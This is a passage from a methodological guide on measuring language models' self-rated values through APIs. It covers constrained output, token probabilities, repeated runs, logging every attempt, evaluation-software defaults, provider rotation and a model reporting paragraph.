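| Remedy | Extra cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained output | Little | Turns refusals into ratings |
| Token probabilities | None, and may save calls | Misreads the first token |
| Asking again | One or more calls per missing rating | Selects replies that are easy to read |
| Second model extracts the rating | Up to one call per reply | Adds the second model's errors |

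With constrained output, the researcher gives the server a format, and at each position the software blocks every token that would break it. The remaining tokens keep their relative probabilities:

p′(i) = p(i) / Σ p(j)

The sum runs over the allowed tokens. Suppose a model would start its reply to the hen statement with "I" 70% of the time, as in "I have no personal opinion", and otherwise with 4 (3%), 5 (18%) or 6 (9%). If only the digits 1 to 7 are allowed, the probabilities become 10%, 60% and 30%, and the expected rating is 5.2. The model in the first section, which never refused, has the same figures, so the researcher couldn't tell the two models apart from the constrained ratings alone.

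*Constrained Decoding* (2026) distinguishes format constraints, which fix only the shape of the reply, such as a JSON object with a text field, from validity constraints, which also list the permitted answers. Under a format constraint, the model can still write a refusal in the text field. Under a validity constraint, it can decline to rate only if the list includes an option for doing so, so a researcher using a seven-point scale can allow "no answer" as an eighth option.

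Constrained output solves the parsing problem. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare pairs of answers and could not parse about 24% of its free-text verdicts, so for the main study he made the API enforce the format. Even with constrained output, the model can reach its output limit before giving a rating, or the text can be too long for it to process, according to *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026), in which models rate how difficult texts are.

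*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) is the most extensive comparison of methods. The researchers described real survey participants to ten open models and had the models predict each person's answers. They tested eight ways of getting an answer on four political surveys, collected 32 million responses, and counted invalid ones as wrong. Constrained output generally predicted people's answers best. Its results were also fairly stable when the researchers reversed the answer options or labelled them with letters. The table gives the agreement between these versions for the larger models (32 to 70 billion parameters), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

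| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of the first token | 0.27 |
| The same, with only valid options allowed | 0.53 |
| Constrained choice | 0.74 |
| Constrained, with reasoning before the choice | 0.69 |
| Free reply, then classification | 0.76 |

For models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, agreement was 0.34 using first-token probabilities and at most 0.20 using any other method.

These results apply only partly to value measurement. Ahnert and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to studies of models' own alignment. They could check each prediction against a person's actual answer, which isn't possible for self-ratings. A method that predicts voters well might still suppress a model's refusals. The agreement figures are more useful, because a self-rating shouldn't depend on the order of the options either.

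### Does the format change the rating?

Asking a model for JSON can change its answer even when nothing enforces the format. Parikh asked 44 models for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a tree", in plain chat and as JSON. He identified 144 cases in which a model had a stable but unusual favourite, and sampled each 20 times in both formats. The answers shifted significantly in 76 of these cases, mostly towards other models' answers. Claude Fable 5 never named cerulean as a colour in plain chat but always did in JSON. Having the server enforce the format as well made the answers hardly any more uniform.

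*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) reports that enforcing an output format can itself make a model's answers worse. In one example, the correct answer was 14, but the constrained model spread its probability over several wrong numbers, with 0.46 on 27. When it first wrote an unconstrained draft, it gave 14 a probability of almost 1.

The two findings are compatible because Parikh's prompts had already asked for JSON, so the models would have written it anyway and enforcement had little to block. Enforcement should distort replies most when the model would otherwise have written something quite different, such as a calculation or a refusal. It therefore makes sense to request the format in the prompt as well as enforce it, and to let the model reason before the constrained part.

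Neither study used rating scales. "Name a tree" has many equally good answers, which leaves more room for a shift than rating a statement the model clearly endorses. But a model nearly undecided between a rating of 5 and 6 could be just as easy to shift. The scale itself also affects judges. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) finds that when judges always pick the most likely token, the scoring format determines how often two texts tie, almost regardless of the judge.

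In the 100-call example, the researcher could test this with another 100 calls that ask for a bare digit instead of JSON. She would have about an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.28 points. She should also compare the number of refusals.

### Token probabilities and a second model

Reading token probabilities avoids parsing and keeps refusals visible. In the example with the 70% chance of "I", the probabilities of the digits add up to 30%, so the researcher can see that most of the model's replies would not start with a rating. But many APIs return probabilities for only the most likely tokens (OpenAI's returns 20), and some return none.

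The method fails if the first token isn't the rating. A model may begin with "My answer is", or the software may split a number into several tokens. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a judge that scored texts from 0 to 100 and produced one digit at a time, so a score of 85 would have entered the data as 8. The researchers found this in a test before scoring began and switched to constrained output, which fixed the error but gave mostly round numbers. A scale from 1 to 7 avoids the splitting problem because each rating is a single digit, but on a scale from −10 to +10 the first token may be only a minus sign.

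Ahnert and colleagues advise against using token probabilities because they gave poor results. Girrbach and colleagues, whose judges rated the quality of answers, found token probabilities at least as good as ordinary ratings for most models. The results may differ because Girrbach's judges gave numbers, while Ahnert's models often had to begin the full text of an option. Ahnert's smaller models and reasoning models also produced many invalid replies with this method. A reasoning model's token probabilities depend on its preceding reasoning, so taking them from one call doesn't remove the variation between runs.

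A second model can extract ratings from replies that a simple program can't parse, such as "I'd lean towards agreeing, though not strongly". In Ahnert and colleagues' version, the same model first answered freely and then classified its own reply. This gave the highest agreement between versions of the answer options, but free replies took orders of magnitude more computing time than a constrained choice. The classification step also allowed only the survey's own options, so it had to assign one even to a reply that expressed no preference. To avoid this, an extractor for value ratings needs a "no rating" option.

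The researcher can keep the cost low by sending the second model only the replies that her program can't parse, which in Kauk's study would have meant at most 40 extra calls. She should also check a sample by hand, including replies that the extractor parsed without difficulty, because if a model turns "not strongly" into a 5 in every run, repeated runs can't reveal the error.

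## What must be recorded and reported so that others can check the result?

If a program reads "not strongly" as a 5 in every run, other people can find the error only by comparing the ratings with the original replies. An audit does this by tracing a published score back through the averages and ratings to the stored replies. A critic may also want to rerun the calculations on the stored data or try different ones. The most demanding check is to collect new data and see whether the new score agrees with the old one within the stated error.

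After a company changes or withdraws a model, a study can still be audited and its analyses repeated if the researcher kept the files, but collecting new data may be impossible. Outsiders can't measure a closed model again once its developer withdraws it. Anyone with a copy of an open model's weights can still run it, though probably on a different server set-up from the original study's.

Żatuchin (2026), in *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, reanalysed his 12,933 stored scores for answers about brands. The language of the question again accounted for 26% of the variance across all answers, but only 5% when he left out English. The classifier had rated 36% of the English answers negative, compared with 0.7% of the others, and English was the only one of the eight languages in the classifier's documented sentiment training data. The difference may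 therefore come from the classifier and not the answers. He dropped his earlier advice on how to divide a budget between runs, languages and models.

The stored scores were enough for this correction, but nobody can collect new answers from the same model versions, because the records identify the models only as "openai", "gemini" and "perplexity". The records also lack finish reasons (the API's codes for why the model stopped), so readers can't search the records for answers that the output limit cut off.

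The original report has to state how large a difference to expect between its result and a repeat's, because new data never match the old exactly. In the 100-call example, the animal score minus the property score has a standard error of 0.14. A repeat has the same standard error, so the difference between the two results has a standard error of √(0.14² + 0.14²), or 0.20. If nothing has changed, 95% of repeats will be within 0.39 points of the original. The original 95% interval is too narrow for this check because it extends only 0.28 points either way, and about one in six repeats would fall outside it even if nothing had changed.

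The expected difference between a repeat and the original also depends on whether both use the same provider. If they do, 95% of repeats should give an overall mean within 0.20 points of the original. With a different provider, and a variance between providers of 0.1, 95% should fall within 0.90 points.

### Before the first call

The researcher should make the following decisions before she sees any results.

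| Decision | Rule in the 100-call example |
|---|---|
| Items | The 20 statements, in a file that doesn't change |
| Scale and prompt | 1 to 7, with the full text of the prompt |
| Runs | Five, on five different days |
| Reading rule | Accept a reply with exactly one whole number from 1 to 7, ignoring repetitions of the scale, and count refusals separately |
| Retries | Up to six attempts after status 429 or 503, and none after a timeout or an unreadable reply |
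| Exclusions | Drop no statement, and report only bounds if more than 5% of the ratings on either subject are missing |
| Main result | Animal score minus property score for these 20 statements |

A researcher can publish a hash of the item file to prove later that the items stayed the same. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one letter gives a different hash. Chen and colleagues published a hash of their list of 150 task numbers before any reported run. A value study should hash the full text of its items as well, because a hash of the numbers doesn't reveal a reworded statement.

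Lin recommends preregistration, which means registering the plan before collecting the data. Model data are so easy to collect that researchers can try many analyses and report the most striking. Three prompt wordings, two rules for reading the answers and two ways of treating failed calls give 12 possible analyses. If these were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 46%. In practice the chance is lower because the analyses share data, but it is still well above 5%. Prompts usually need trial and error, so Lin suggests registering in two stages, first the plan for developing the questionnaire and then the final protocol.

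The researcher should develop the prompt on statements other than the 20 used in the measurement. If she tries wordings on those 20 until the model stops refusing, she may choose one that also changes the ratings. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) gives the same rule for capability tests and calls breaking it one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

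The same guidance recommends starting with small runs to catch bugs. A small run sent slowly won't reach the rate limits, so the pilot should make as many parallel calls as the main study, use the same output limit, and log every field. A pilot can still miss rare problems. If all 40 calls in a pilot succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 7%.

### During collection

Researchers should first record the exact model they used. Lin recommends recording the specific endpoint name, such as gpt-4-0125-preview, and cites work that found substantial changes in GPT-4's performance on several tasks between its March and June 2023 versions.

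A dated model name in the request doesn't prove which model answered, so Levy Yeyati and colleagues recorded the model name that the API returned with every reply. Chen and colleagues' program stopped the experiment if the returned name changed. They also logged the "system fingerprint", a code that some providers return to identify the server configuration. Scores varied about as much between runs with the same fingerprint as between runs with different ones, so configuration changes were not the main source of variation in that benchmark. The returned name is still only the provider's claim, so tests of endpoint identity are useful.

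Developers usually announce a hosted model's retirement date in advance, and researchers should check it before starting a study. To follow a model family over several years, researchers should measure the old and new snapshots side by side while both are available. Otherwise they can't tell whether a later change in the scores came from the new model or from something else that changed. For an open model, they can save the weights and record the version of the software that ran them.

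A researcher who uses an aggregator also has to keep the provider constant. On OpenRouter, she does this by naming one provider and setting `allow_fallbacks` to false. By default, OpenRouter may choose a provider that doesn't support every setting in the request, and that provider ignores the unsupported ones. Setting `require_parameters` to true makes OpenRouter skip such providers.

Kauk required providers to support every parameter he sent, but he sent no temperature or top_p. The requirement therefore covered his reasoning setting and output limit, while each provider's defaults determined the sampling.

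Within each run, the researcher should shuffle the statements and save the order. If the order is fixed and a rate limit always takes effect after the 15th call, the same five statements lose ratings in every run. Levy Yeyati and colleagues kept the same order throughout, arguing that it couldn't matter because the calls had no conversation history. Without that history, earlier statements couldn't influence later ones, but a rate limit could still affect the same statements each time.

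A researcher comparing several models or conditions should alternate between them within each run, so that a server problem affects them all about equally.

### Control items

Control items are statements that the researcher sends repeatedly to detect changes in the endpoint and leaves out of the score. Statements that the model rates near the middle of the scale work best, because a rating already at the maximum of 7 can't rise. A control with a known answer, such as "Reply with the number 3", is also useful because it can reveal a faulty chat template or a faulty rule for reading ratings from replies.

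Suppose she sends four control statements three times each in every run, which adds 60 calls to the study. With a run variance of 0.5, the average of 12 control ratings has a standard error of 0.20. Two runs would have to differ by about 0.8 points for her to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, so she could notice a very different model but not a small drift. To detect a shift of 0.3 points between two dates, she would need about 90 control calls on each date, at about a dollar per date at Kauk's prices.

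A larger set of controls is most useful when a researcher collects missing ratings weeks later or continues another study. If the control ratings have shifted, she should repeat all the statements, because new ratings would not be comparable with the old ones. Stable control ratings are weaker evidence that nothing has changed, since a change could affect only statements on certain subjects.

### What one record contains

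Here is an invented record of a hen-statement call that failed once and then succeeded.

| Field | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Planned rating | Animals 7, run 1 | Animals 7, run 1 |
| Request | "Rate your agreement with this statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). It is wrong to keep hens in small cages so that eggs cost less. Reply with one digit. Your answer:" | Same text |
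| System prompt | None | None |
| Settings | Temperature 1, top_p 1, reasoning off, output limit 200 tokens, no seed, no response cache | Same settings |
| Requested model | example-model-2026-08-15 | example-model-2026-08-15 |
| Returned model | None | example-model-2026-08-15 |
| Requested provider | Provider A, fallbacks off | Provider A, fallbacks off |
| Returned provider | Provider A | Provider A |
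| Time sent (UTC) | 12 October 2026, 14:03:07.4 | 12 October 2026, 14:03:09.7 |
| Time received (UTC) | 14:03:07.5 | 14:03:10.5 |
| Attempt number | 1 | 2 |
| Status code | 429 | 200 |
| Error message | Rate limit reached, retry after 2 seconds | None |
| Finish reason | None | Stop |
| Raw reply | None | "5" |
| Parsed rating | None | 5 |
| Versions | Prompt 1.0, reading rule 1.0, program commit a41c9e2 | Same versions |

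The commit is a code that identifies the exact version of the program. A reader who suspects a bug can run that version on the raw replies and see whether it produces the same ratings.

If the researcher had kept only the second attempt, the call would seem to have worked the first time. She couldn't calculate how often the provider refused calls, or check whether ratings that needed a retry differ from the others. Chen and colleagues kept a row for every reply their program couldn't read, then removed duplicates created by retries before counting the types of failure. The attempt numbers in the example likewise let an analysis count each planned rating only once.

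The researcher must remove secrets from the logs before publishing them, above all the API key. A copy of the complete request often includes the key, and anyone who finds it can make calls at her expense. Error messages can contain account or organisation names. It is safest if the program never logs any of these, since it is easy to miss one when cleaning thousands of records later. If a key does get published, she should cancel it, because deleting the file doesn't remove copies that others have made.

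Publishing everything can also spoil a test, because the items may end up in the training data of later models. Epoch AI publishes full logs for most of the benchmarks it runs, but blocks automated programs from reading them. For FrontierMath, its set of very hard maths problems, it shows logs only for ten public questions. A researcher with a new value questionnaire could similarly withhold some statements and publish only a hash of them. Auditors would need private access to those statements.

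### Counting what arrived

After collecting the data, the researcher counts the planned ratings, attempts, returned replies and valid ratings in each cell. For the 100-call example, the totals by subject might look like this.

| | Animals | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Planned ratings | 50 | 50 |
| Attempts | 52 | 59 |
| Returned replies | 50 | 49 |
| Valid ratings | 49 | 48 |

One property call failed all six attempts, and six other calls (two about animals, four about property) succeeded on the second attempt. The model also refused to rate one statement on each subject. Having fewer replies than attempts suggests a problem with the provider or the connection, while having fewer valid ratings than replies suggests refusals or formatting problems. The counts for each cell belong in a data file, because these totals don't show whether the two missing property ratings were for the same statement.

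Kauk published such a file, with the number of calls and valid answers for each combination of model and reasoning setting. He also shared the raw replies and gave a reason for including or excluding each of 344 models. A critic can therefore apply a stricter reading rule or leave out some of the models he analysed without paying for new calls.

The researcher should then repeat her analysis under other rules for missing answers. Suppose the valid ratings average 5.6 for animals and 4.6 for property, a difference of 1.0. Depending on the three missing ratings, the difference could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2, so they can't change the conclusion. She should also check whether the result changes without the six ratings that needed a second attempt.

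Raw replies can also explain a strange score. On a multiple-choice science test where guessing gives 25%, Epoch AI measured 15% for Yi-34B-Chat. The model often failed to use the required answer format, and Epoch AI gives no points for such answers. A reader who saw only the score might conclude that the model was worse than chance at science.

### What evaluation software does by default

Many researchers use existing software instead of writing their own. One such tool, Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), runs the items, retries failed requests and writes a log. Its defaults suit capability tests, and some need attention in a value study. In Inspect, a "sample" is one item in one run. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* and *Model Concurrency* describe most of the defaults in this table.

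| Event | What Inspect does by default | What to do in a value study |
|---|---|---|
| A rate limit or brief fault | Retries the request automatically | Check in the pilot that the log shows every refused request |
| An error in a sample | Stops the evaluation | Set a tolerance in advance |
| A failed sample | Doesn't retry it | Allow retries only for errors unrelated to the rating |
| A failed task in a set of evaluations | Retries it, up to ten times | Report the number of retries |
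| A reply blocked by a content filter | Scores whatever the model produced | Count it as a refusal |

A limit on failed calls across the whole study can still leave one subject with many missing ratings. If the researcher lets Inspect continue with up to 10% of samples failing, ten of her 100 calls can fail without stopping the evaluation. If all ten were about property, a fifth of the property ratings would be missing, and depending on what those ratings would have been, the property score could fall anywhere in a 1.2-point range.

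When Inspect retries a sample, it keeps the original errors in the `error_retries` field. UK AISI warns that retries can shift the results if certain inputs fail more often and so get more chances to succeed. It recommends comparing retried samples with the rest. Inspect's `score_on_error` option gives failed samples a score. That can make sense when a crash counts as failing a task, but a value study should leave it off.

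Inspect's refusal setting covers only replies that the API marks as blocked. If the model writes "I have no personal opinion", the API reports it as a normal reply, so the researcher's own rule for parsing replies has to classify it as a refusal.

Inspect has two kinds of time limit. The ordinary limit includes time spent waiting to retry, so a busy server leaves less time for the model's reply. The "working limit" excludes those waits, as UK AISI explains, so it is the better choice for a value study.

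After an interruption, Inspect's `eval-retry` command keeps the completed samples, runs the rest and writes a new log, leaving the old one intact. The researcher should publish both logs, because the new samples may have been run on a different day. If the program crashed, Inspect keeps samples not yet written to the log for three days. An auditor should be careful when retrying other people's logs, because a retry runs whatever code is specified in the log.

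### One provider or several?

Using a single provider keeps differences between providers out of the data, but the result then applies only to that provider's endpoint. If the claim is about the model on any provider's servers, spreading the 100 calls over five providers instead of one reduces the standard error of the overall mean from 0.32 to 0.16.

The best choice depends on what the researcher wants to say.

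| Purpose | Recommended design |
|---|---|
| Compare two prompts or two training versions of a model | One provider for both |
| Compare closed models | Each developer's own API |
| Describe an open model in general | At least five providers, with results for each |
| Describe what an aggregator's customers receive | Default routing, with the provider of every call recorded |
| Repeat an earlier study | The original provider first, then others |

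In the first case, a shift that affects all ratings equally cancels out. It may not cancel if the provider treats the two versions differently, for example by storing only one of them with 4-bit weights.

If she uses several providers, she shouldn't let the aggregator distribute the calls. Using one provider on Monday and another on Tuesday isn't ideal either, because she couldn't tell a provider effect from a change between days. She can solve this without extra calls by rotating the statements among the providers. She divides the 20 statements into five groups, each with two animal and two property statements. On the first day, each provider gets one group, and every day the groups move on by one provider. After five days, every provider has rated every statement once, and every day's run has included all the providers.

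This design still needs a fixed provider for each call. If a provider refuses a call, the program should retry the same provider later, because switching to another would make the design unbalanced.

For most studies of a single open model, rotating among providers seems a better default than using one. It costs the same, and readers usually take a result to describe the model, not one company's servers. A researcher who needs to detect a small change should stay with one provider and limit her claim to that endpoint.

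### What official guidance covers

In January 2026, the US standards institute NIST published AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks, and asked for comments until the end of March. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as preliminary.

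Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) responds to a draft that says evaluators should consider publishing results for each item as well as averages, and should qualify their claims. The draft treats the release of full transcripts as an emerging practice. It presents the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, but the Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement and want evaluators to report the variance between runs for each task. Their evidence comes from more than 500 benchmark runs with AI agents, but the argument applies equally to ratings, since a single run can't show whether a model answers consistently.

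The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published guidance in July 2026 to complement NIST's. It asks evaluators to keep complete logs of inputs and outputs, including separate logs for judge models, and to record the model version, provider, program version and all settings. It also asks them to label each log as a test, development or final run, so that nobody mistakes pilot data for final results.

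The Network's guidance explicitly excludes propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave or respond in certain ways. Self-ratings of values are closer to these evaluations than to capability tests, but the guidance on records still applies to them with little change. The Network also recommends checking for faulty servers by comparing results with the developer's published scores. This is harder to do for value questionnaires because developers seldom publish scores for them.

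If a report omits a setting, others may never be able to explain why their results differ. Anthropic reported 65% for a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a science test, while Epoch AI's average over 16 runs was 55%. Epoch AI believes the settings differed, but it can't identify the exact source of such gaps because people who report scores often omit the prompt and temperature.

### A model reporting paragraph

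For the 100-call example with a single provider, the main text of a paper could report the measurement like this.

> We asked example-model-2026-08-15, served by Provider A, to rate 20 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), ten about protecting animals and ten about protecting property. We ran the full set once a day from 12 to 16 October 2026, with one statement per call in random order, at temperature 1, with reasoning off and provider fallbacks disabled. We obtained 97 of 100 planned ratings. One property call failed after six attempts, and the model refused twice, once on each subject. Six ratings needed a second attempt after a rate-limit error. The mean rating was 5.6 for animals and 4.6 for property, a difference of 1.0. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.7 to 1.3 for these 20 statements and 0.1 to 1.9 if we treat them as a sample of possible statements.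 Whatever the missing ratings would have been, the difference would lie between 0.8 and 1.2. The single-run intraclass correlation (ICC) across statements was 0.67. The average of 12 control ratings varied by at most 0.4 points between days. We tested only one endpoint, during one week. The preregistered plan, prompts, code and records of all attempts are in the public repository.
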